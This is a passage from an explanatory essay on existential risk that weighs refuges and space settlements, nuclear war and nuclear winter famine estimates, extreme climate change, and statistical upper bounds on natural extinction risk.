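where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Take an invented example in which the three probabilities are 20%, 50% and one in a thousand. The refuge would then rescue humanity's future once in 10,000 times. Stronger walls could at most double that, by raising the second probability to 100%. The third is so small because it requires everyone else on Earth to fail.

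Beckstead considers which of the catastrophes proposed by other writers could meet the second and third conditions, without assessing how likely each one is. He calls some of them "overkill" because they would also kill the people in the refuge. These include alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines that consume the living world, and physics accidents that destroy the planet.

"Underkill" disasters, at the other extreme, leave so many people and resources that recovery would not depend on a refuge. Earthquakes and hurricanes are in this group, although Hanson included both in his argument. Rock can bear only so much pressure before it breaks, which appears to cap earthquakes at a magnitude not much above 9.6, whereas a power law has no upper limit. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Physical limits probably apply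 to hurricanes too. Hanson's curve therefore can't be extended to human extinction for earthquakes or hurricanes, though how far it extends for wars and plagues remains an open question.

A third group of catastrophes does permanent or very long-lasting damage to the environment. Beckstead includes climate change, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts in this group. The occupants of a refuge would eventually have to come out into the same damaged world as everyone else. Turchin and Green say their submarines would be useless if the biosphere failed to return to normal within roughly 10 to 50 years.

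### Could the people in a refuge be the only survivors?

Refuges would be most valuable in a catastrophe that killed everyone outside them and then passed. Beckstead finds very few candidates for such a catastrophe. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war would leave many people alive at first and threaten the survivors mainly through hunger, which he considers separately. It is hard to see how the two sides in a conventional war could destroy each other's food supplies at the same time, or why they would attack the world's more than 100 uncontacted peoples.

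That leaves two possibilities, both requiring someone to intend human extinction. One is an engineered pandemic. The people in a refuge would be the sole survivors only if the pandemic reached every isolated people on Earth but not the refuge. Beckstead allows that an attacker might spray a pathogen from aircraft, or design one that spreads through animals or the environment.

The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose casing would turn into radioactive cobalt-60 when it exploded. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so about one thirty-second of it would remain after 26 years. People might have to stay underground for decades, whereas government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food. But Beckstead found no public record that anyone had built a cobalt bomb, and according to a 1950 analysis, the radioactive material was unlikely to spread evenly enough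 to kill everyone.

Turchin and Green think that Beckstead underestimates the dangers of pathogens and cobalt weapons. They argue that an attacker might release many pathogens at once, and in 2017 they cited a Russian nuclear torpedo project as a sign of renewed interest in cobalt weapons. They also argue that disasters in which a refuge would help are more common than disasters too severe for a refuge to survive. Asteroids 10 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer than those 1 kilometre across, and asteroids 100 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer again. If refuges help only with the middle size, about 97% of these impacts are too small for refuges to matter, 3% are the right size and 0.1% are too large.

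This calculation counters the claim that refuges would usually be overwhelmed, but not Beckstead's main objection. It assumes that a refuge could make the difference between survival and extinction in every 10-kilometre impact, but people disagree about whether such an impact would kill everyone outside. Turchin and Green accept that in the most plausible catastrophes more people would survive on land than in submarines.

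Mirror bacteria are a more recent and better candidate for a catastrophe that only people in refuges would survive. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use, and nobody has yet made one. *The four pillars* describes an extreme scenario in which a single mirror organism infects people, animals and plants, persists in soil and dust, and spreads around the world within several months. Dust might carry such an organism to uncontacted peoples even if no traveller reached them. People in a refuge with filtered air would then have an advantage over everyone outside.

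Several people have tried to turn this idea into a practical design. In 2022, *Bioweapons shelter project launch* suggested that one refuge could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By December 2024, Horn, in *Last Line of Defense*, was proposing a much cheaper inflatable plastic shelter with several high-grade air filters in series. Fans keep the air pressure higher inside than outside, so air leaks out rather than in. Horn estimates that at large scale the materials could cost less than $10,000 per person for each year of protection. A first commercial unit, for up to four people, was expected to cost $39,000 for the protective shell alone. These figures come from a prospective seller, as Horn has started a company and may manufacture the shelters.

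Filtered air would satisfy Beckstead's second condition more easily than his third. If the organism also killed crops and remained in the soil, the long-term environmental damage would outlast a year's supplies, and a shelter stocked with only that much would just postpone its occupants' deaths. They would need to grow food indoors or make the land outside safe again.

### What a refuge might add when others survive

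Beckstead finds a stronger case for refuges in famines and social collapse, even though he expects other people to survive both. In a social collapse, he thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive, which is at least 800,000 people from a population of 8 billion. A refuge holding 1,000 would contribute at most about one survivor in 800, and its supplies would add similarly little to the farms, buildings and warehouses still standing. It would therefore have to contribute something other than extra people or supplies, and hunters and farmers outside would already have most of the skills that Hanson wants to preserve.

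A purpose-built refuge might help by being isolated. Suppose the world had enough food to keep everyone alive for one year, but harvests failed for five. If people shared the food equally, they would all starve after it ran out. If a fifth of them received all of it, they could live until farming resumed. Fighting or demands for equal shares might prevent any group from keeping enough, but a secret and distant refuge could escape both. Beckstead concedes that its occupants might conceivably be the only survivors. He also notes that an armed group that seized a few grain elevators, or an isolated community of survivalists, could survive without such a refuge.

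A refuge could also help survivors coordinate. Survivors of a terrible pandemic might be scattered and unable to organise, while people in a refuge would already be together in a working group, with food, tools and useful skills. Turchin and Green expect such a group to help the scattered survivors recover. They worry that people living in the ruins of an industrial society would find it easier to loot than to make things, and would lose the skills they needed before there was nothing left to loot. A large island that kept its schools and defences could avoid this.

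Recovery may depend on culture as well as skills and supplies. Beckstead cites the historian Joel Mokyr's argument that advanced technology arose from a particular set of European practices in science and industry, and might never have appeared without them. If that is right, uncontacted peoples could preserve the species without ever rebuilding an industrial civilisation, and people from a refuge might have a better chance of rebuilding one. Beckstead considers this perhaps the most plausible way for refuges to matter after a period of intense destruction. In that case, refuges would prevent a permanent loss of potential rather than extinction, since the species would have survived anyway.

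### Protection against the unforeseen

Jebari proposes refuges as protection against catastrophes missing from Beckstead's list, so the argument does not depend on any of the listed ones. Beckstead accepts that nobody can rule out an unforeseen catastrophe that only people in a refuge would survive, but he considers it unlikely. He sees no reason to expect unknown catastrophes to differ from the known ones, nearly all of which would do too much damage for a refuge to help, do too little for one to be needed, or work through hunger and social collapse.

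That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the known catastrophes are not a random sample. They are the ones people had thought of before 2014. Mirror bacteria are not named among them, although they would fall under engineered pandemics, for which Beckstead had already made a partial exception. This one example doesn't overturn his generalisation, but it suggests that new technology could add more cases like it.

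A refuge also protects against only some unknown catastrophes. Thick walls and filters help with any that arrive suddenly and pass within a few years, but do little against one that lasts for centuries. If many refuges shared one design, a single cause could disable them all (common-cause failure), which is why Jebari asks for barriers that differ as much as possible.

### Settlements in space

A settlement on the Moon or Mars would be much more isolated than a refuge on Earth. Elon Musk has proposed moving a million people to Mars as a backup for humanity. Beckstead's conditions apply there too, and the second is partly easier to meet, because distance would protect settlers from disease, famine and war on Earth. Distance would protect them less reliably from a hostile AI that could travel through space.

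But settlers who survived the catastrophe would still die when their stores or spare parts ran out if they depended on deliveries from Earth. Nobody has yet shown how to make a settlement self-sufficient. The settlers would also have to raise children. Astronauts lose bone and muscle in weightlessness, and Jebari notes that nobody has studied infants growing up in reduced gravity. The gravity of Mars is about a third of Earth's, which may or may not be enough for children to develop healthily.

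The third condition is that no one on Earth could do what the settlers could. In their work on islands, Turchin and Green argue that good shelters on Earth would protect people from most of the catastrophes they could survive in temporary refuges on the Moon or Mars. Their exceptions are very large asteroid impacts, several lethal diseases that stay active for a long time, and massive, irreversible warming. A settlement that could not send people back could still preserve the species by itself if it were large enough and needed nothing from Earth.

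Jebari estimates the cost of a lunar colony from a 2009 figure for a four-person base, $35 billion to build and $7.35 billion a year to run. For 80 people, this comes to about $700 billion to build and about $150 billion a year to run. The calculation assumes costs rise in proportion to the number of colonists, and leaves out the industry they would need to become self-sufficient. Jebari thinks the true figure could be two or three times higher. Cheaper launches would reduce it. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway, which would spread the cost.

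Some of these problems could be tested on Earth. A research station on Devon Island, in Arctic Canada, already simulates life on Mars, but it holds only about six people for part of the year and cannot grow enough food to support them. Turchin and Green propose trying to turn it into a self-sufficient community before anyone attempts one on Mars. If people can't do this even where the air is breathable, they won't be able to do it on Mars.

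## Could nuclear war or climate change kill everyone?

A large nuclear war could kill most people on Earth, and most of the deaths would be from starvation in countries that were not bombed. In the best-known estimate of such a famine, about a billion people would still have enough food two years after the war. Climate change works more slowly. It could make large regions uninhabitable, but it is hard to see how it could do so everywhere.

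### Blast and fire

In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, modelled how several nuclear wars would affect the world's food. In the largest war, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The explosions kill 360 million people, about one in six people in those countries.

Most people would survive the initial explosions and fires of a nuclear war because cities cover so little of the Earth. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons and burned about 13 square kilometres. If the burned area rises in proportion to yield, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons would burn about 380,000 square kilometres, which is roughly the area of Japan and a quarter of 1% of the world's land. Nearly everyone in Africa, South America, southern Asia and Oceania would still be alive, along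 with most people in the countries under attack.

### Fallout and the cobalt bomb

A nuclear explosion near the ground pulverises soil and buildings and carries the debris up with radioactive material from the bomb. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes intense local fallout within 24 hours and longer-lasting global fallout from the smaller particles. The radiation from fresh fallout weakens about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so it falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. People downwind who stay in a basement for those two weeks avoid most of the dose.

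Radiation doses are much smaller far from the explosions. University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation of a regional nuclear war. The war involves 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, according to takoekino.pro's *Британские ученые смоделировали климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе Украины и России*, a Russian-language summary of the research. After ten years, about 40% of the radioactive contamination has landed in the Southern Hemisphere. Yet people in the worst-affected distant countries receive only 0.9 millisieverts over 50 years, less than the average person receives from natural sources in six months.

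Xia's largest war has about 290 times the explosive power of the Exeter one. Multiplying the dose by 290 gives a crude estimate of about 260 millisieverts over 50 years, roughly twice the natural background. Strikes on nuclear power stations would raise the dose, while explosions high above cities would produce less local fallout. Such a dose would cause many cancers, but it would not stop people from living long enough to have children. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement of a Stanford University lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts deaths from fallout at about a tenth of deaths from the explosions.

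A cobalt bomb would be designed to produce long-lasting fallout. Cobalt in its casing would capture neutrons from the explosion and become cobalt-60, a strong source of gamma rays. Its radiation takes about 53 years to weaken by a factor of a thousand, compared with two weeks for ordinary fallout. The physicist Leo Szilard raised the idea in 1950 as a warning that nuclear weapons might one day be able to kill everybody.

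To kill everyone with radioactive cobalt, an attacker would need to spread a lethal dose over every inhabited place. Most of the cobalt would fall into the sea. Rain brings down most fine particles, so wet regions would receive much more than deserts. If the cleanest inhabited place received a hundredth of the average, the attacker would need a hundred times as much cobalt as if it fell evenly. People there could reduce their dose further by living underground or scraping away contaminated soil.

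Armed forces also have little reason to build such weapons. According to a comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, altering warheads to prolong their radiation would reduce their explosive yield and require a large change in strategy.

### How smoke could darken the whole planet

Burning cities are the greater danger to people far from the explosions. If many fires merge into a firestorm, they draw in air from all sides and send smoke up in a single hot column. Water vapour condenses as the column rises, releasing heat that pushes the smoke higher.

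How long the smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes many particles within about a week. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so smoke can remain there for years. Soot, the black carbon in smoke, absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which makes the smoke rise further. Satellites observed this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when some smoke rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March.

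Xia's team assumed that the largest war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, where it would absorb sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Temperatures over the world's cropland would then fall by as much as 14.8°C. The cooling would be greatest in the first two years and last for more than a decade. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than today at the coldest point of the last ice age. The interiors of continents would cool most, because the sea holds so much heat. *Ho Hum Nuclear Winter* quotes figures from *Scientific American* for a war using the world's entire arsenal, in which temperatures fall by a global average of 7 to 8°C, but by more than 20°C over large parts of North America and more than 30°C over much of Eurasia.

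Hot soot in the stratosphere would also destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, report greater ozone losses from small wars in the tropics than from large ones at higher latitudes. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) predicts a significant rise in sunburn, especially among people with light skin, and estimates the additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. The damage to harvests matters more for survival, because people can cover their skin or stay indoors at midday, while crops remain exposed.

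### How much soot would get there?

Scientists have argued about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate since the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of nuclear winter and the physicist Edward Teller replied that the uncertainties were too great to know. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes a lasting division between university and civilian government scientists, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, who mostly doubt it. Ross sides with the first group and argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture. Such interests may explain which questions each group asks, but we can't use them to determine how high smoke would rise.

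Three quantities determine the result:

soot in the stratosphere = material burned × soot produced per tonne × share that reaches the stratosphere

Forecasts of the soot from a nuclear war multiply three estimates together, so errors in the estimates also multiply. If the true values were each half what the modellers assumed, a forecast of 150 million tonnes would fall to about 19 million.

It is uncertain how much material burned in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, let alone how much would burn in a future nuclear attack. The Nagasaki fire covered about a quarter of the area of the Hiroshima fire, possibly because Nagasaki had less fuel in reach, more firebreaks, and hills that blocked the heat. Modern cities contain different materials, and nobody knows how well their rubble would burn after a blast. *COMBUST* (2025) addresses part of this problem by estimating the combustible mass in built-up areas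 across the 48 contiguous US states.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a simulation and found that little soot would reach the stratosphere. But the simulation left out the heat that condensing water releases, which can raise a plume by several kilometres, as the National Academies point out. The moisture also forms clouds and rain that wash soot out of the plume. Nobody has measured how efficiently rain removes soot after a nuclear explosion, so adding water to a model could raise or lower the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere.

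How high smoke rises and how long it stays up also depend on its composition. About 2% of the Australian wildfire smoke was black carbon and nearly all the rest was organic material, while some simulations of nuclear war assume pure black carbon, which rises faster and stays up longer. Burning cities would probably produce sootier smoke than forests, because large urban fires run short of oxygen, but the share of black carbon is unknown. The Australian fires also provide a rough test of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies estimate that 28% of the particles did, plus or minus 27 percentage points.

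The review did no modelling of its own and did not settle the dispute. It proposed smaller wars for future studies, the largest with 2,000 warheads, and noted that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. A United Nations panel is due to publish its assessment in 2027.

The 150-million-tonne estimate is still useful for judging the risk of extinction. If people could survive that much soot, they would be even more likely to survive a much smaller amount. The true amount could be larger, but the harm might not grow in proportion, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, additional smoke has less left to block.

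### From cold to famine

Crops grow more slowly in the cold and may not ripen before the next frost. Less sunlight and weaker monsoons reduce harvests further. Xia's team fed the simulated weather into models of maize, rice, soybeans, wheat and ocean fish, then estimated how many people each country could feed once it had used up its stored food.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Fall in crop calories | Deaths from explosions | People without food after two years |
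|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that international food trade stops, that people eat half the grain they now feed to livestock, and that each country shares its food to keep as many people alive as possible. The calculation uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. Even in the worst case, 1.4 billion people have enough food, or 1 billion if the explosions kill only people who would otherwise have had enough.

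This count covers only the first two years, and the worst harvests come in the third and fourth. Xia's team also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, all of which would increase deaths. On the other hand, they assumed that farmers would keep planting the same crops in the same places and that nobody would develop new sources of food.

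The losses vary between countries. If people change their eating and farming habits very little, the food available in the second year falls by about 99% in China, Russia and the United States, but by 67% in India. India's remaining food would still be enough to feed several hundred million people if they received all of it.

Australia does best in the model because its wheat harvest shrinks only slightly or even grows as the weather cools, and wheat would supply almost half of Australians' calories once trade stopped. New Zealand suffers less than most countries because the surrounding ocean limits the cooling and less soot reaches the Southern Hemisphere. Both would probably attract refugees, and some regions could go hungry even if the national average was sufficient. But to cause extinction, the war would have to kill everyone in these countries as well as in the north.

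Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University have since modelled the same kind of war. Global Village Space's *Scientists outline 'nuclear winter' scenario* reports that they also found a drastic reduction in agricultural production, with maize falling by about 80%. However, many of the studies rely on the same climate data, as *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* explains. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because if that data exaggerates the cooling, all the crop estimates based on it will be too pessimistic.

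Toon expects that environmental damage and social breakdown together could kill about ten times as many people as the nuclear explosions, a total approaching the world's population. Even if 99% of people died, 80 million would survive.

### How much food would one person in a thousand need?

One person in a thousand is 8 million people. In 2010 the world's food supply averaged 2,855 kilocalories per person per day, and Xia's team took 1,911 as enough to survive on. The share of normal supply that the 8 million would need is therefore

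1/1,000 × 1,911/2,855 ≈ 0.067%

or about one part in 1,500. If the supply fell by 90%, the remaining tenth would be 150 times what they needed. Even after a 99% fall, they would need only a fifteenth of what was left.

Stored food reduces the requirement further. One day of the world's normal food supply would feed 8 million people for about four years, so a little over a day's supply would last them five years without any production, provided it remained edible and they could get to it.

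Fishing alone might feed 8 million people. Wild fish from the sea provide about 0.5% of the world's calories, so half the usual catch would supply nearly four times what that many people need. In the 150-million-tonne case, the growth of plankton, on which marine life depends, falls by 37%, much less than the fall in crops. Crews would need boats that run without imported fuel, but people fished from small sailing and rowing boats long before they had engines.

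Total food production therefore can't explain how a famine would kill everyone, but equal distribution could. If production fell to a tenth of normal, equal shares for 8 billion people would be 286 kilocalories a day each, and everyone would starve. The same food could keep 1.2 billion people alive if it all went to them. In a real famine, some people would have more food than others, and as people died, the same harvest would feed a larger share of the survivors.

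Conflict could interrupt that process. Hungry people might eat the seed grain, kill breeding animals or burn food stores they could not capture. An army might take a village's whole harvest and then lose it to another army. This could lead to extinction only if it happened in almost every place with food, including islands that few armed groups could reach. Such violence could make the death toll far higher than an estimate based on the harvest figures, but people fight over food in order to eat it, so the winners would usually have some left.

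### Food that needs little sunlight

Some foods could reduce the famine itself. Researchers call them resilient foods because people could go on producing them in the dark or cold:

- Mushrooms grow on dead wood and straw, and need no sunlight of their own.
- Seaweed grows in dimmer light than most crops. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. Much of it would have to become animal feed or biofuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on it.
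- Some bacteria grow on natural gas or hydrogen, and factories can dry them into a protein-rich powder.
- Enzymes can break down wood and crop waste into sugar, possibly in converted paper mills.
- Simple greenhouses and cold-tolerant crops could keep some farmland in use, particularly in the tropics.

Xia's team did not include any of these foods in their estimates. They thought large-scale production could save lives, but that it would be hard to make all the changes before stored food ran out. Growing bacteria in steel tanks requires electricity, spare parts and trained staff, which a country might no longer have. Seaweed and mushrooms don't need a factory, so they could help even isolated communities. If these foods worked at scale, they could save billions of people. They would make less difference to whether anyone survived, since a small population could live on fish, stored grain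 and the remaining harvests.

### What one climate scientist thought the chance was

In 2012 Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, asked Luke Oman, a climate scientist who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, about the risk of human extinction. Oman estimated a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 that nobody would survive the study's 150-million-tonne scenario. He expected survivors to live mainly by fishing and less productive farming, with little or no fuel or fertiliser.

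Oman based this on the Toba supervolcanic eruption in Indonesia about 70,000 years ago, which he thought might have cooled the climate by a similar amount for a similar time. People survived it with far less technology. He also thought the outcome would depend on the Southern Hemisphere, where he gave only a 1 to 5% chance of conditions materially worse than Toba produced, compared with 20 to 30% in the north.

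These numbers imply a good deal of confidence that people can adapt. If nearly all the risk comes from cases where the south does worse than it did after Toba, an overall risk of 1 in 10,000 means that the chance of extinction is at most 1% even in those cases. If that chance were 10%, the overall risk would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200.

Oman acknowledged that he had little evidence and had not made an estimate of this kind before. He said that later studies suggested less cooling from the Toba eruption than earlier ones had. If the human population had still crashed at the time, he said, people would be more vulnerable to cold than he had assumed, which would significantly raise his estimate. Much larger arsenals would also raise it, though by less than their size might suggest, because the number of cities that could burn is limited. Two colleagues he consulted answered "very close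 to 0" and "very low probability".

An estimate this low also depends heavily on whether the argument behind it is sound, for the reason Ord and colleagues give. If there were a 1% chance that the comparison with Toba is badly wrong, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, that alone would add 1 in 2,000 to the risk. The exchange is therefore better evidence that a specialist thought survival very likely than that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

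### Where people could live on a hotter Earth

Under current policies, the world is heading for a little under 3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100. That would cause more deadly heatwaves, damage tropical farming and force many people away from low-lying coasts. Warming would kill everyone only if no group anywhere on Earth could grow food or stay cool.

Humid heat sets the clearest physical limit on human survival. Sweat cools the body only if it can evaporate, so scientists measure the danger with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading from a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade will overheat and die within hours. Experiments with young adults suggest the limit in humid air is closer to 31°C.

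Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that some regions would begin to exceed a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C at about 7°C of global warming. At 11 or 12°C of warming, most of the places where people now live would do so. With the lower limit, both would happen at less warming. But much of Canada, Scandinavia, Siberia, southern South America and New Zealand, along with high mountains in the tropics, would be among the last places to become too hot. These places could not support 8 billion people, because some have poor soil or dark winters, but a few million people would need only a small part of them.

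Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues estimated in 2016 that releasing 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, roughly all the known fossil fuel resources, would warm the Earth by 6.4 to 9.5°C by 2300. Feedbacks might add to this. In 2019, Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated the low clouds that shade parts of the subtropical oceans and found that they could break up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level. Losing their shade would add about 8°C. The model represents a small patch of cloud in detail and the rest of the climate very simply, so the threshold is uncertain.

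About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than before industrialisation, and mammals, including early primates, lived across much of it. This is some reassurance that people could survive on a very hot planet. However, that warming took far longer than today's, and those animals did not depend on farming, so it is unclear how many people could adapt to such heat within a few centuries. A runaway greenhouse effect, the most extreme possibility, would boil away the oceans and kill everyone, but climate scientists think that burning fossil fuels is very unlikely to start one.

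### Have scientists neglected the worst cases?

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that climate scientists had paid too little attention to warming above 3°C and how it might lead to a global catastrophe. They worried more about chains of failures than about heat killing everyone. Several harvests might fail at once, countries might fight over food and water, and the disruption might leave people less able to cope with an epidemic. They also warned about plans to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a war or another disaster stopped the spraying, the warming it had prevented would occur within a few years, when people were least able to adapt.

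Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied that research had, if anything, paid too much attention to extreme futures, because thousands of studies used scenarios with implausibly high emissions. They also worried that exaggerating the danger could spread despair and lead to bad policy. Kemp and colleagues answered that moderate emissions could still cause extreme warming if the climate proved more sensitive than expected, and that studies using high-emissions scenarios did not necessarily examine famine, war or social collapse.

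Both sides can be right about the research they describe. Scientists have often modelled a very hot climate without modelling what people would do in it. The chains of failure that Kemp and colleagues describe are a good reason to study collapse, and they could make a nuclear war more likely. But to cause extinction, they would also have to kill the people in cooler regions who could feed themselves without trade, and neither side has described how that would happen.

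## Could a natural disaster kill everyone?

*Homo sapiens* has lived through at least 200,000 years of asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and ice ages. That record almost rules out a high annual risk of extinction from natural causes. The natural events that might kill everyone happen millions of years apart, and some people could probably survive most of them.

### What 200,000 years of survival implies

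Suppose that natural causes have the same chance, m, of wiping out humanity in any given year. The chance of surviving for T years is then

P = e^(−mT)

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They infer this from how long humanity has survived. The less likely a given risk would have made that survival, the more confidently they reject it. A species facing an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, and one facing a risk of 1 in 87,000 would have about a 10% chance.

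A longer record gives a lower limit, so the result depends on when the record begins.

| Starting point | Years survived | Risk is probably below | Risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
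| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The limit of 1 in 870,000 in the last row applies only to disasters that would kill every kind of human at once, because it is based on the genus, which has survived for 2 million years even though most of its species have died out. *Homo erectus* died out after more than 1.7 million years, and *Homo habilis* after about 700,000.

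These limits cover hazards that nobody has thought of, which a list of known dangers could not do. They also don't require the risk to have been constant, because if it varied, they apply to its average. But they are only upper limits. A true risk of one in a billion would fit the record just as well. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a rule that gives an actual estimate for something that has not happened in n years:

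P = 1/(3n)

For 200,000 years, this gives about 1 in 600,000 a year, or roughly 0.2% per thousand years.

### Does survival distort the record?

Only a species that has survived can study its own past, so the past might look safer than it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would kill all observers.

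In one of their examples, each period of history has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and humanity survives only 10% of eruptions. Humanity then survives 55% of periods, made up of the 50% with no eruption and the 5% with an eruption that people survive. Survivors looking back would find eruptions in only 5 of every 55 periods, or one in eleven, although the true frequency is 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In a world that dangerous, humanity would survive ten periods only about once in 400 times, so a long past is strong evidence that the world is safer than that. Survivors who find eruptions in one period out of eleven should conclude that eruptions happen about that often. Once they know how many eruptions there were, knowing that none was fatal adds no information about how often eruptions happen.

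Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would exist whatever had happened there. She would take humanity's long survival as evidence that the risk is low. A person on Earth who knows the same history has essentially the same evidence, so Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion. He expects some philosophers to object to using ordinary reasoning about chance when the outcome affects how many observers exist.

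Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the bias as real but find that it is probably small. They model several ways a species might become able to study its own past. If this happens through a single chance step, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even when the step takes billions of years on average. In a very dangerous world, a species would usually have to take that step early or die first, so its scientists would look back on a short history, which is why a long history is still evidence of safety.

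The bias is severe only if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long past, even if it had survived by luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such fixed timing implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

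Extinction rates for other mammals provide a check on these limits, because human scientists could exist whether or not a given species of deer or bat had died out. The highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. That is well below both limits based on a 200,000-year record.

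### Are people today easier to kill?

Baum also objects that people have changed a great deal over the past 200,000 years, while the hazards have stayed much the same. A solar storm in 1859, the Carrington event, disrupted telegraph systems. Storms of that size happen about once every 100 to 500 years, so foragers must have lived through hundreds of them unharmed. Their survival gives no information about what such a storm would do to a society that depends on electricity.

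Baum also mentions volcanoes near the Strait of Malacca, a busy shipping route, and in Taiwan, where factories make many of the world's computer chips. Even a fairly small asteroid could do enormous damage if a government mistook its explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space caused a military reaction.

Humanity's 200,000-year survival record is also weaker evidence about slow hazards than its length suggests, because *Homo sapiens* has lived through only one or two cycles of ice age and warm period, and civilisation has not lived through any.

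Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. But they point out that for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have made the danger at least 14 times greater under their most cautious limit, or 870 times greater under their lowest.

Baum's argument is strongest for civilisational collapse, which he counts as a global catastrophe in its own right. A solar storm could cause extinction only if it also killed the people who can feed themselves without electricity. Baum imagines a catastrophe that only subsistence farmers could survive, striking a future population that has none, but today's world still has many. People also live on every continent and store food, whereas early *Homo sapiens* lived mainly in Africa and stored very little. These changes have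 probably made direct extinction from a natural disaster less likely, even if they have made collapse more likely.

### How often the worst events happen

The intervals below come mostly from estimates collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Each is a long-run average, and the actual time between events varies.

| Event | Average interval | Main danger to people far away |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | Cooling and poor harvests |
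| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | Fires, darkness and cold |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | Cooling and less rain |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million years | Long-lasting changes in climate and oceans |
| Dangerously close supernova | 100 million years | Loss of ozone |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 to 330 million years | Loss of ozone |

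Two intervals in the table are short enough to conflict with the limits. If large eruptions happened every 17,000 years and always killed everyone, they would almost certainly have ended the species by now, so if they are that frequent, nearly all of them must be survivable. The interval for asteroids at least a kilometre across conflicts only with the limit of 1 in 870,000 for the genus *Homo*. If every such impact killed everyone, the genus would have had about a 2% chance of lasting 2 million years.

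### Asteroids and comets

The genus *Homo* has probably lived through about four impacts by asteroids at least a kilometre across. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once every 15 million years.

The best-known asteroid impact happened 66 million years ago in what is now Mexico. The asteroid was about 10 kilometres across, and the impact is the leading explanation for an extinction that killed around three-quarters of all species. In 2017, Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated its effects, assuming that fires put 15 billion tonnes of soot into the air, a hundred times as much as in the largest nuclear war that Xia's team modelled. The simulated Earth was too dark for photosynthesis for more than a year.

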